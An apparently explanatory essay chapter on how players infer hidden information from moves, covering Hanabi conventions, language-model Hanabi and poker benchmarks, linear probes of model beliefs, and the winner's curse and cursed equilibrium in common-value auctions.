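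Computer programs can use conventions that few people would want to learn. In five-player games, a program called HatBot has the hinter work out the best action for each of the other four players. Each player can play or discard any of four cards, so there are eight possible actions, numbered from 0 to 7. The hinter also has eight possible signals, naming either a colour or a number to any of the four players. Suppose the best actions are 3, 6, 1 and 5. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, so the hinter sends signal 7. The player whose action is 6 can see the other three hands and works out 3, 1 and 5, which add up to 9. Adding 6 makes 15, and no other number from 0 to 7 gives a total with remainder 7. The other players work out their own actions in the same way, so all four learn what to do from one hint, whatever its literal content. A related program averaged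 24.89 points with five players.

### One belief for the whole table

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learns its own conventions. Its central idea is a public belief, which is the set of probabilities an observer would assign to the players' cards after following every public move but seeing nobody's cards. Every player can calculate the same public belief from the shared record, so nobody has to model what another player thinks they know.

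Before each move, the program selects a rule for the player whose turn it is. The rule gives a move for every set of cards that the player might be looking at. All the players run the same calculation with the same random numbers, so they all know the rule. Fay applies it to the hand she actually sees, and everyone updates the public belief:

P(*f* | *u*) ∝ 1[rule(*f*) = *u*] × B(*f*).

Here *f* is a hand that Fay might be seeing, *u* is her move, and B(*f*) is the public belief before it. The bracket is 1 if the rule would have produced that move and 0 otherwise, so everyone rules out the hands that would have led Fay to do something else. The muddy children eliminate possible worlds in the same way. But a two-player game begins with about 6.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> possible pairs of hands, so the program stores separate probabilities for each card and estimates the update from a sample of hands.

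Two copies of the program averaged 24.17 points, or 23.92 when lost games counted as zero. They had learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", and the partner played that card on its next move more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the players' information came from conventions, and the rest from the literal hints and counting cards.

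The method works only if the partner follows the rule. Bard and colleagues describe SmartBot, a hand-written program that also tracks public knowledge and assumes its partners play as it does. With other partners, it can rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards. When the researchers teamed up learning programs from separate training runs, the teams scored barely above zero.

### Seventeen language models

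Language models start without a private code, though they may have read about Hanabi strategy in training. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size, and a team that lost all its lives kept the points it had. There were three main settings:

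- Explicit card facts. The prompt lists what hints have directly stated about each card, such as "this card is red", but not what they have excluded.
- Supplied deductions. Software adds every colour and number that each card could still be, given all the hints so far. The prompt also offers strategy advice and asks the model to calculate probabilities.
- Own notes. The model gets only direct hints about its own cards. It has to work out everything else, including what its teammates know, and write notes for its next turn.

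The first two settings roughly match the first two kinds of evidence in Fay's hint. In all three settings, the model has to infer why a partner chose a hint. The table gives the average score across the four team sizes, rounded to the nearest point.

| Model | Explicit card facts | Supplied deductions | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 16 | 12 |
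| o4-mini | 15 | 15 | 11 |

When given deductions, the best models scored between about 15 and 18, depending on the number of players. An earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, reports that experienced people and specialised programs consistently score above 20. Ordinary players score lower. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699 human scores from a board-game website, and the best models would rank near the top of the lowest quarter of these.

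Models that don't reason at length before answering mostly scored below 10, and nearly all of them did worse with the supplied deductions and advice. They followed simple instructions such as "always play the safe move", but their answers became confused when the prompt required them to calculate probabilities.

These results also cast doubt on DeepSeek R1's odd two-player score of 6.0 in SPIN-Bench. Ramesh and colleagues got 14.2 from the same model with a simple prompt. They point out that SPIN-Bench doesn't report how many games it used.

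### Keeping track for sixty turns

A typical game lasted more than 60 turns. When the models had to keep their own notes instead of receiving deductions, o3's score fell by 1.2 points, Grok-3 Mini's by 2.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's and o4-mini's by about 3.7 each. They had to remember hints and notice that cards change position whenever someone plays or discards one.

The researchers checked some of these notes by having o4-mini compare them with the software's record in five-player games. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3 Mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's scored 0.25. o4-mini also lost more points, as one would expect if bad notes cause bad play. But this comparison covers only two models and five deals, and o4-mini was also the judge.

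In a smaller experiment, Grok-3 Mini played one five-player deal ten times with the SPIN-Bench prompt, which includes deductions made by software, and averaged 14.5. When the researchers removed the deductions, the average rose to 15.4. When they kept the full deductions and added advice and a request for probabilities, it was 16.1. The differences are small and come from a single deal, but they suggest that giving a model correct deductions doesn't ensure that it uses them. Clue agents with a possibility matrix benefited much more from it, perhaps because the matrix eventually contained the answer, whereas a Hanabi player who knows what a card could be still has to decide what to do with it.

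### Unfamiliar partners

Copies of one model may read hints in the same way, which could help them as a team. Ramesh and colleagues therefore put a single Grok-3 Mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents, with every agent keeping its own notes. These mixed teams scored about 1.7 points more than teams of o4-mini alone, but less than teams of Grok-3 Mini alone. They did not collapse as the separately trained programs did, although this was only one pair of models.

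Partners with strong conventions are a harder test. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained programs on more than 100,000 online games between people who shared a large set of conventions. DeepSeek-R1 then played 100 games with these human-like partners in each condition, scoring zero in any game where all three lives were lost.

| Player joining the human-like partners | Two players | Three players |
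|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Best specialised program without human data | 21.04 | 12.87 |

The 21.04 comes from a program that the researchers could run only with two players, so the last row compares different programs. With three players, DeepSeek-R1 beat every other method that had access to no human games or only the small public set.

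In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1's median score was zero both with and without the conventions, so it lost all its lives in at least half the games. Its average with the conventions was still 9.91, so the games it survived with them must have averaged about 20 points or more. It could evidently play well with these partners for a whole game, but it often lost all three lives first.

People also find it hard to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experts with more than 500 hours of play scored lower than two trained programs when paired with unfamiliar partners of varying skill. The experts did better than the programs only when their partners were also experts.

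### What training changed

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B, which is far smaller than the models in the table. Training it to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3 Mini raised its score by only about one point. They then used reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples in which an AI judge had rated the possible moves. On new deals, the model's score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 when it was given deductions, and from 1.7 to 8.3 when it used its own notes.

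Some of the improvement from imitation came from learning basic strategy, such as pointing out 1s early and then playing them. The reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model broader skills. In Riedl's number search with ten agents, the model's groups won about 72% of games after the training, up from 61%. The model also correctly answered 43.6% of questions about the order of events in very long texts, up from 37.2%, which suggests that it had become better at keeping track of events.

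### Asking players what a hint meant

None of these scores measures whether a player understood a partner's reason for a hint. To study this, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, had the hinter in five-player games write down why it was giving a hint and how it expected the recipient to interpret it. The recipient then wrote down what it thought the hinter meant.

An AI judge then compared the statements. It scored first-order theory of mind by how well the receiver's interpretation matched the hinter's reason, and second-order theory of mind by how well the hinter had predicted that interpretation. All 14 models scored higher on first-order than on second-order theory of mind.

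First-order scores correlated at 0.76 with points in the game, and second-order scores at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because each correlation is based on 14 models, with one data point each, and the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance. More capable models might also be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, without one causing the other.

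Individual models show that understanding hints is not enough. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Qwen3 30B on both measures, 82 against 73 for first-order and 70 against 54 for second-order. Yet it averaged only 1.8 points out of 25, while Qwen averaged 4.9. (Even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged just 7.5 here, about half of what it scored in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues, so these scores depend heavily on the set-up.)

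### When a belief graph helps

In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave models a belief graph, which records what each player knows about the cards and what each player thinks the others know. The graph made a clear difference on only one of six single-turn problems, a version of the finesse. In that problem, a partner has hinted at a card that the model must not play until another player has played the card below it.

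Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weak model, solved the finesse in 80% of attempts with the graph in its prompt, 10% without it, and 4% with a false graph. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash solved it in about 20% of attempts whatever the graph contained. Its success rate rose to 100% when software used the graph to rank three possible actions and the model had to choose one of them. This result seems to rest on only about five attempts.

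Neither improvement shows that a model understood its partner, because the software had already solved the problem. The graph's text included the instruction "Do not play card 3", and the ranked list put the right answer at the top with a much higher score than the wrong one. The model only had to follow the software's answer. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B was right only 10% of the time when it could choose something outside the list, though it was right every time when it had to choose from the list.

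The graph was more useful for collecting facts. When the relevant discards were scattered over 15 turns of history, it raised accuracy from 70% to 100%. When the prompt already summarised them, accuracy rose only from 90% to 100%. In complete games, removing the transcript from the prompt raised the average score from 2.8 to 4.2. Adding conventions raised it to 6.4, but that average comes from five games. A related version with extra information about partners averaged 3.9 over 12 games.

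### Losing track or missing the intention

A team can lose points because its players forget what hints have established, or because they remember but miss why a partner gave the hint. The evidence for forgetting is much clearer. All four models in the table scored lower when they had to keep their own notes, and the check of those notes found many errors.

The best teams stopped at about 17 points even when software had worked out what every hint stated and excluded, so forgetting can't fully explain their scores. Failing to infer teammates' intentions is a natural explanation for the rest, but the scores can't confirm it. Ramesh and colleagues describe the prompt in that setting as a snapshot of the current position. It showed that a card was a 1 but not who had said so or when, which makes it hard to work out why a partner gave the hint. When the researchers added several specialised helper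 agents, including one that read the full list of moves and guessed at teammates' intentions, five-player scores rose by only 0.8. In two-player games, the guesses made results so erratic that the researchers removed that helper.

Players can also lose points for reasons unrelated to their partners. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, then became careful. Some models tried to put a green 5 on a green 2, saying this would earn three points.

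The finesse problem is better evidence that the model misses other players' intentions. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the other five problems every time but usually failed this one, even when its prompt included the correct beliefs, so it had the facts it needed. However, this is a single position, and the model might not know the tactic.

Gil's position would make a cleaner test. Researchers could give a model the full record and ask how likely his newest card is to be white, then ask again after saying that Fay rolls dice to decide which card to hint at and whether to name its colour or number. The probability should then fall to 27%, the figure from the literal content alone. A model that answered 27% both times would have kept track of the cards but ignored Fay's reasons. A wrong answer to the dice version would mean that the model had lost track of the cards or miscounted.

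## Poker and Liar's Dice: what bets and bids say about a hidden hand

Unlike Hanabi players, who want teammates to understand their hints, poker players want opponents to misread their bets. They sometimes bluff, betting on a weak hand to make the others fold. Bets still carry information, because a player who bluffed with every weak hand would lose too much when called.

### What a bet says in a three-card game

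Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. Two players use a three-card deck of a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player either checks, adding nothing, or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second either folds, giving up the pot, or calls, adding a chip and comparing cards. If the first player checks, the second can also check, and the higher card wins. If the second player bets instead, the first has to fold or call.

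Suppose you play second and hold the Queen. Your opponent is equally likely to have the King or the Jack. In one equilibrium of the game, the first player always bets a King, always checks a Queen, and bets a Jack one time in three. If your opponent bets, Bayes' rule gives

P(King | bet) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

If your opponent checks, the chance of a King falls to 0, because this player never checks one.

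Calling the bet costs you one chip and could win the three already in the pot. You lose the chip three times in four and win three chips one time in four, so on average you gain nothing, the same as if you fold. That balance depends on how often your opponent bluffs:

| How often the opponent bets a Jack | Chance of a King after a bet | Average gain from calling with the Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | −1 chip |
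| One time in three | 3/4 | 0 |
| Always | 1/2 | +1 chip |

What you can infer from the bet also depends on your own card. Since this opponent never bets a Queen, you could infer from the same bet that they had the Jack if you held the King, or the King if you held the Jack.

Bids in Liar's Dice give similar evidence about hidden dice. In the smallest version, two players each roll one die in secret, then take turns making higher claims about the two dice together, such as "at least one five", until one challenges the other's claim. Suppose your opponent opens with the face they actually rolled 60% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other five at random. When they bid "one five", the chance that they have a five rises from 1/6 to 3/5. Each later bid calls for another update, so an early mistake can carry through the whole game.

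### Two gaps and how to look for them

Sobotka and colleagues studied a larger version of Kuhn poker, in which three language model agents play each other with 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. They also used The Chameleon and repeated two-player games. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, everyone gives a one-word clue, and the group tries to identify the player who doesn't know the word. In the two-player games, the model chooses between two actions for up to 30 rounds against a program that picks actions with fixed probabilities.

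The researchers wanted to separate the observation-belief gap from the belief-action gap. Suppose an agent holds the Queen and knows that its opponent never bluffs. If the opponent bets and the agent still thinks the chance that the opponent holds the King is 1/2, the agent has an observation-belief gap. If the agent is certain that the opponent holds the King but calls anyway, it has a belief-action gap. The models that could predict a partner's next Rock but kept choosing their own moves evenly had the same kind of gap.

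One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Sobotka and colleagues did this, but they also looked inside three models whose developers have published the weights: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. While a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers, **h**. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a hidden fact from this list:

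*f*(**h**) = **Wh** + **b**.

Here **W** and **b** are weights that the researchers fit to examples. For poker, the result is one score for each possible card, and a further step turns these scores into probabilities. For each of 2,000 hands, the researchers recorded the card an opponent held and the numbers just before the model chose its move. Without changing the model, they fitted the probe on 65% of the hands, used 15% to choose its settings, and tested it on the rest.

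*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a paper about models trained on poker records, gives a reason to expect a network to contain information about hidden hands. To predict a player's next move well, a model has to weigh the hands the player might hold.

### Better beliefs inside than in words

The probes beat the models' own answers in four of five comparisons, including the one about an opponent's card in poker. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and instead measured how closely the model's internal state matched its representation of each possible word.

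The probe had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on about 1,300 poker hands with the answers attached, while the model had to answer without such practice. The probe could therefore have learned how these particular opponents bet, which the model might not have worked out. To check whether their probes were doing the reasoning themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of formula directly on the payoffs and past moves. It did no better than chance at identifying an opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, while the probe did much better, so the model must have done some of the reasoning. But they ran this check only with Llama in the two-player games, so the poker result is less certain.

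Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of an observation-belief gap, because even a perfect reasoner can't always name a hidden card. The researchers tested for the gap more directly by measuring how beliefs change. After each bet, they gave the opponent's model the same public history with each of the 20 cards in turn, and measured how likely it would have been to make that bet. These probabilities show how far the bet should have moved a belief about this particular opponent. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the correct changes and the changes in the probed belief.

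The correlation had fallen below half its starting value by the third turn in poker, and after about ten rounds in the two-player games. The models' stated beliefs also drifted from Bayesian updating, so the decline can't be only an artefact of the probes.

Llama's internal record of past moves was also uneven. In round 15, a probe could learn to read the opponent's first and latest moves from the model's internal state much faster than the middle ones. This suggests that the model gives extra weight to the first and latest moves, even though only the number of each kind of move matters against an opponent with fixed probabilities. However, how easily a probe can read a move doesn't establish how much that move affects the next decision.

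The models' beliefs about their opponents also became less accurate when they had to combine several steps. When the prompt gave two possible strategies for the opponent, the larger models' probes identified the right one more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each possible opponent had different strategies for red and blue rounds, and was sometimes near chance when the model had to derive the strategies from payoffs. Yet in a version of this last and hardest condition, Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time, more often than in the easier conditions. As in Rock, Paper, Scissors, a model could apparently use past results to choose well without identifying its opponent.

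### What the decoded beliefs would have earned

To measure the belief-action gap, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned by always playing the best reply to the belief the probe decoded. They did this for 1,000 of the two-player games, but not for poker. In about 95% of those games, the best reply would have earned more than the model's own play.

The 95% figure counts every improvement, however small, and a model that gives the worse action even a little probability will usually fall short of a best reply. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play got 34.4% of the way from choosing at random to the best possible result, and acting on the decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

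Some of this loss has nothing to do with the opponent. Because the payoffs were random, in about half of the games one action should be better whatever the opponent does. In the researchers' sample prompt, for example, action B earns 9.6 points instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. An agent can choose correctly here by comparing the payoffs, without any belief about its opponent. Scoring these games separately would show how much of the gap comes from failing to use a belief.

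The letters used to label the actions also affected Llama's choices. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Listing B first made no difference, so Llama favoured the letter A rather than whichever option came first. Adding the decoded belief to the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs.

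The researchers then tried to change the models' beliefs directly. In poker, they shifted a model's internal numbers in the direction that the probe associated with a stronger opposing card, then checked whether the model played more like it did when the opponent really had such a card. gpt-oss did so only about half the time, no better than chance. The same method worked in around 70% of trials in the two-player games.

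One objection is that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, and a model that ignores such information isn't acting against its belief in the ordinary sense. Sobotka and colleagues reply that they define a belief as the information a linear probe can recover, and that failing to use it is the gap they mean. They also argue that the parts of the network that choose the action could use this information, because they begin with the same kind of linear calculation. This is a fair defence of the payoff result, which depends only on the information being there, but it gives "belief" a much weaker meaning than most readers would expect. The better evidence that models act against their beliefs is that all three models would also have earned more by following the beliefs they stated in words.

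This part of the result looks much weaker in newer models. The researchers repeated the tests of stated beliefs with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose internal states they couldn't inspect. Following its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, though this rose to 28.1% with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every comparison and showed little of the letter bias. Their updates still drifted from Bayes' rule as games went on, but more slowly.

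### Scoring every decision in five games

Kingston and colleagues used only the models' statements and actions as evidence. They tested Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B in Kuhn poker, one-die Liar's Dice and three other games. Each model faced a program that always bets, one trained by playing against itself, one that plays close to an equilibrium, and one designed to calculate Bayesian best replies. The researchers scored each of the roughly 1.2 million decisions the three models made without memory.

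In 10 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model never varied its action although the reference player did. Eight of these came from OLMo in Kuhn poker and Mistral in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with one shared card. Against all four opponents, each model made the same move from a given seat whatever card it held. Mistral still chose the same action when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so it wasn't just picking whichever came first.

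This state-blind play depended on small details of the set-up. When OLMo had a running summary and a transcript of recent hands, the share of its Kuhn poker decisions that stayed the same from hand to hand fell from 100% to 29%. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 0.2 reduced OLMo's state-blind share from 100% to 0% even without memory. That doesn't prove OLMo had begun to respond to its cards, because random choices can differ between situations by chance. An earlier version of the prompt had also roughly reversed the results for OLMo and Mistral in this game.

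The researchers compared each model's stated beliefs with the equilibrium posterior, the correct belief about an opponent who plays the near-optimal strategy. The measure was total variation distance,

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|,

which is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one belief into the other. It is 0 if the beliefs are identical and 1 if they have no possibilities in common. In the Queen example, an agent that ignores the bet gives the King and the Jack 1/2 each, while the posterior is 3/4 and 1/4. The distance is ½ × (1/4 + 1/4) = 0.25.

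The models' stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 away from the correct posterior, compared with about 0.35 for a belief that spread its probability evenly. The researchers also scored a frozen belief, which takes the correct posterior at the agent's first decision in a hand and keeps it for the rest of the hand. The frozen belief was only 0.167 to 0.180 away, but the comparison unfairly favors it because, when the agent acts second, the posterior at its first decision already takes the opponent's first move into account.

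Later decisions give a fairer comparison, because by then the opponent has made a move that the frozen belief does not account for. The table shows these results and how often the models' actions over the whole game were best replies to their stated beliefs.

| Model and game | Error of stated belief, later decisions | Error of frozen belief, later decisions | Actions that fit the stated belief | Fit expected by chance |
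|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Kuhn poker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63% | 50% |
| OLMo, Kuhn poker | 0.42 | 0.38 | 52% | 50% |
| Mistral, Kuhn poker | 0.46 | 0.36 | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen, Liar's Dice | 0.44 | 0.54 | 44% | 14% |
| OLMo, Liar's Dice | 0.46 | 0.46 | 9% | 13% |
| Mistral, Liar's Dice | 0.37 | 0.43 | 18% | 11% |

Qwen's score of 0.50 in Kuhn poker is the distance between even odds and certainty when there are two possible cards. An equilibrium opponent's bet would have shown which card it held, but Qwen still gave each card the same chance. In Liar's Dice, Qwen and Mistral learned something from the bids, since their beliefs were closer to the posterior than the frozen belief was. Qwen's actions in that game also fitted its beliefs much more often than chance would predict.

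With memory (the summary and transcript), all three models' stated beliefs were further from the equilibrium posterior than without it. This might partly be because the models had seen how their opponents actually played, which this posterior doesn't take into account.

### Why two separate questions limit the conclusion

A mismatch between belief and action is hard to interpret because the belief prompt told the model to assume an opponent it couldn't exploit, while the action prompt described no opponent. A model could reasonably call with the Queen because it expected frequent bluffs, then state a belief that fits an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. The belief prompt also set out three steps for updating, so the stated belief partly reflects how well the model follows instructions. Kingston and colleagues plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

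They checked whether the models' actions followed more accurate beliefs than the ones the models stated, and found no sign of this. Overall, the actions agreed with the equilibrium posterior about as often as with the stated beliefs, relative to chance.

A mismatch also doesn't always lower the score much. At 80% of decisions in Kuhn poker and 56% in Liar's Dice, the models' chosen action was within 0.01 points of the best one, assuming near-optimal play afterwards. In Kuhn poker, for example, calling and folding with the Queen earn the same on average against a bettor who plays the equilibrium strategy.

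### Frontier models in full-size poker

All three of these models are small by current standards. Tests of stronger models mostly use Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. Correct beliefs are much harder to calculate in hold'em, so most of these tests report winnings, which depend heavily on luck. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average winnings of six models over 5,000 hands, at 31.8 chips per hand, but the margin of variation was 42.4.

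*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) scored individual hold'em decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to estimate its chance of winning and the pot odds, meaning the price of a call as a share of the final pot. Both are 1/4 in the Queen example. The model then had to restate a rule for comparing the two, announce a decision and act. Its actions matched a simple reference rule 62.1% of the time.

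The agents almost always did what they announced. In a separate run, Haiku's action contradicted its stated decision 0.7% of the time. An automatic search for phrases such as "should raise" had given a rate of 26.4%, mainly because it counted options that the model had mentioned and rejected. An earlier paper, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), reported a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their decisions. Wang instead places the gap between the reasoning and the announced decision.

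About a third of the errors that Wang could classify came from misapplying the rule, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7%. Under the rule, Haiku should have raised, but it called because it rated its hand as only marginal. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

These may not have been bad poker decisions. The rule came from Wang's prompt, and the reference action depended only on pot odds and a chance of winning estimated from 500 simulations. If those simulations gave the opponents random cards, the estimate left out everything the bets revealed. A player who correctly became cautious after a large bet would then be marked wrong. The experiment shows that Haiku departs from a rule it has just restated, but not whether it learns from bets.

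In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had newer models play 5,000 two-player hands each against a superhuman poker program, and used a statistical method to remove much of the effect of luck. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and GPT-4 lost 136.2. A player who folded every hand would have lost 64.6.

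Better scores may also come from better software around the model. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play from models that receive calculated features of each hand and matching strategy advice. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 this way. Such software may partly interpret the bets for the model, as the possibility matrix helped interpret moves in Clue.

Provost and colleagues also examined the models' decisions and written reasoning, and found that GPT-5.3 misremembered its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. They think the models don't consider the whole range of hands an opponent might hold, but their charts give only indirect evidence for this. The charts show how the models play each of their own opening hands, and a model could play its own cards predictably even if it read its opponent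 well.

GPT-5.3 played predictably. When an opponent opened with a raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this would know that it held one of those best hands whenever it raised again. The benchmark doesn't fully measure how much this habit could lose, because its program doesn't adapt to particular opponents. Similarly, you could call every bet with the Queen in Kuhn poker and lose nothing by it against an equilibrium player, but an opponent who noticed would stop bluffing, and you would then lose a chip with each call.

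## Common-value auctions: what winning and losing bids reveal

Unlike poker players, who see a bet before responding to it, bidders in a sealed auction have to commit before they see any other bid. They therefore need to work out in advance what they could infer from winning.

In 1983, Bazerman and Samuelson had business students bid for the value of jars of coins and paper clips without telling them that each jar was worth $8. The students guessed $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The winning bids came from the few students who overestimated a jar's value, even though most underestimated it.

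In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. Drilling rights are the usual example, because the oil under a tract is the same for every company but the companies' estimates differ. In 1971, three petroleum engineers argued that oil companies had earned poor returns because winning bidders ignored what winning implied, which is that their estimates were probably too high. Many economists doubted that companies would keep making such a costly mistake, and the industry data could be explained in other ways, so researchers ran laboratory experiments. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes many of them.

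### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Suppose each of *n* bidders gets an estimate equal to the true value plus an error, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −*e* and *e*. The *n* errors divide this range, which is 2*e* wide, into *n* + 1 gaps with an average width of 2*e*/(*n* + 1) each. The highest error is one gap below *e*, so on average it is

*e* − 2*e*/(*n* + 1) = *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

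With five bidders and *e* = 12, the gaps average 4, so the highest estimate is 8 too high on average, although the estimates overall average out to the true value.

If your estimate is 100 and you know nothing else, you should expect the item to be worth 100. But if everyone bids by the same rule, you win only when the other four estimates are lower than yours, so once you learn that you won, the expected value falls to 92. (The calculation differs slightly for estimates near the edge of the possible values.) Bidders who don't allow for this tend to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

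In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a bid of 92 would only break even on average. In equilibrium, bidders in this design bid almost exactly *e* below their estimates, which here means bidding 88 and making an average profit of 4.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all five bidders bid their own estimates, the price is the second-highest estimate, which is 4 too high on average. With only three bidders, the price would be the middle estimate, which is right on average, so the winner would break even on average with the same naive bidding.

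### What visible drop-outs add

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If bidders can see each other drop out, they can learn from those exits before they have to commit.

Suppose five bidders have estimates of 84, 88, 92, 96 and 100, no estimate can be off by more than 12, and all of them reason well. The lowest bidder leaves when the price reaches 84, which reveals that bidder's estimate and tells the others that the item is worth at most 96. The bidder with the estimate of 100 also knows that the item is worth at least 88, and so should stay until the price reaches the midpoint, 92. The other three make the same calculation with their own estimates and leave at 86, 88 and 90, so the bidder with the highest estimate wins at 90.

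If the first bidder had stayed until 92, the item could have been worth anything from 88 to 104, with a midpoint of 96. A bidder who sees the drop-out price can therefore replace the average correction of 8 with one that fits this auction.

Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996), in *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions*, found that human bidders took account of the prices at which others left, but that a simple rule of averaging the estimates described their behaviour better than the equilibrium rule did. Averaging the five estimates above also gives 92, and a bidder can average them without realising that winning is evidence of a lower value.

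### Cursed equilibrium

In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) developed a general theory of this mistake. They assume that players correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know.

In one example, a used car is for sale at a fixed price of $1,000. It is equally likely to be bad, and worth nothing to anyone, or good, and worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a bad car, so the buyer should refuse. A buyer who ignores why the seller agreed would still think the car has a 1/2 chance of being good, value it at $1,500 and buy it.

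The parameter χ (the Greek letter chi) measures how strong the mistake is, from 0 to 1. If another player takes action *a*, the probability that a cursed player gives to that player having information *t* is

[(1 − χ) × σ(*a* | *t*)/σ̄(*a*) + χ] × P(*t*).

Here P(*t*) is the probability before the action, σ(*a* | *t*) is how often a player with information *t* takes the action, and σ̄(*a*) is how often players take it on average. The formula is Bayes' rule when χ is 0, but when χ is 1 the probability stays at P(*t*), so the player learns nothing from the action. In the car example, the buyer puts the chance of a good car at χ/2 and wrongly buys if χ is above 2/3. In Kuhn poker, a fully cursed player (χ = 1) with the Queen would leave the chance of a King at 1/2 after a bet, instead of raising it to 3/4.

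This gives a precise meaning to ignoring what a move reveals, as distinct from failing to notice the move. The cursed buyer knows that the seller has agreed, and that sellers agree half the time, but doesn't connect the agreement with the quality of the car. Such an agent could pass a test of literal theory of mind that asked only what others would do. It could also react sensibly to competition. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found that experienced bidders responded to the strategic side of an auction but not to what winning implied about the item's value.

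Eyster and Rabin compared their theory with several sets of experimental data. With one exception, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than 0 did. They also proved that, under a symmetry assumption, cursed bidders overpay on average only when at least four of them bid, which agrees with the second-price example above.

One difficulty is that players usually need experience to know how often others take each action, and experienced players should notice that they keep losing money. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) therefore keeps the faulty inference but drops the assumption that players predict each other correctly. Their method starts with every possible action and deletes any that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about the others. It then repeats this step, allowing only beliefs in which the others choose from the remaining actions.

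In one example, a market is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 knows which it is and enters only if it is good. Player 2 doesn't know. Player 2 gains one point by entering if player 1 also enters. If player 1 stays out, player 2 loses one point by entering a good market and five by entering a bad one.

Player 1 stays out only when the market is bad, so entering is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2 to player 2. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to stay out a quarter of the time, but calculates the loss in that case using the ordinary odds of a good market. The average loss is then 2 instead of 5, so entering seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4.

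Other theories attribute such mistakes to players thinking too few steps ahead about one another. In this game, they predict that a player who thinks two steps ahead will stay out. But Cohen and Li's cursed player enters no matter how many steps ahead it thinks, because it makes the same error at each step. If a language model had this problem, reasoning longer about its rivals' plans might not help.

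### GPT-4o as a bidder

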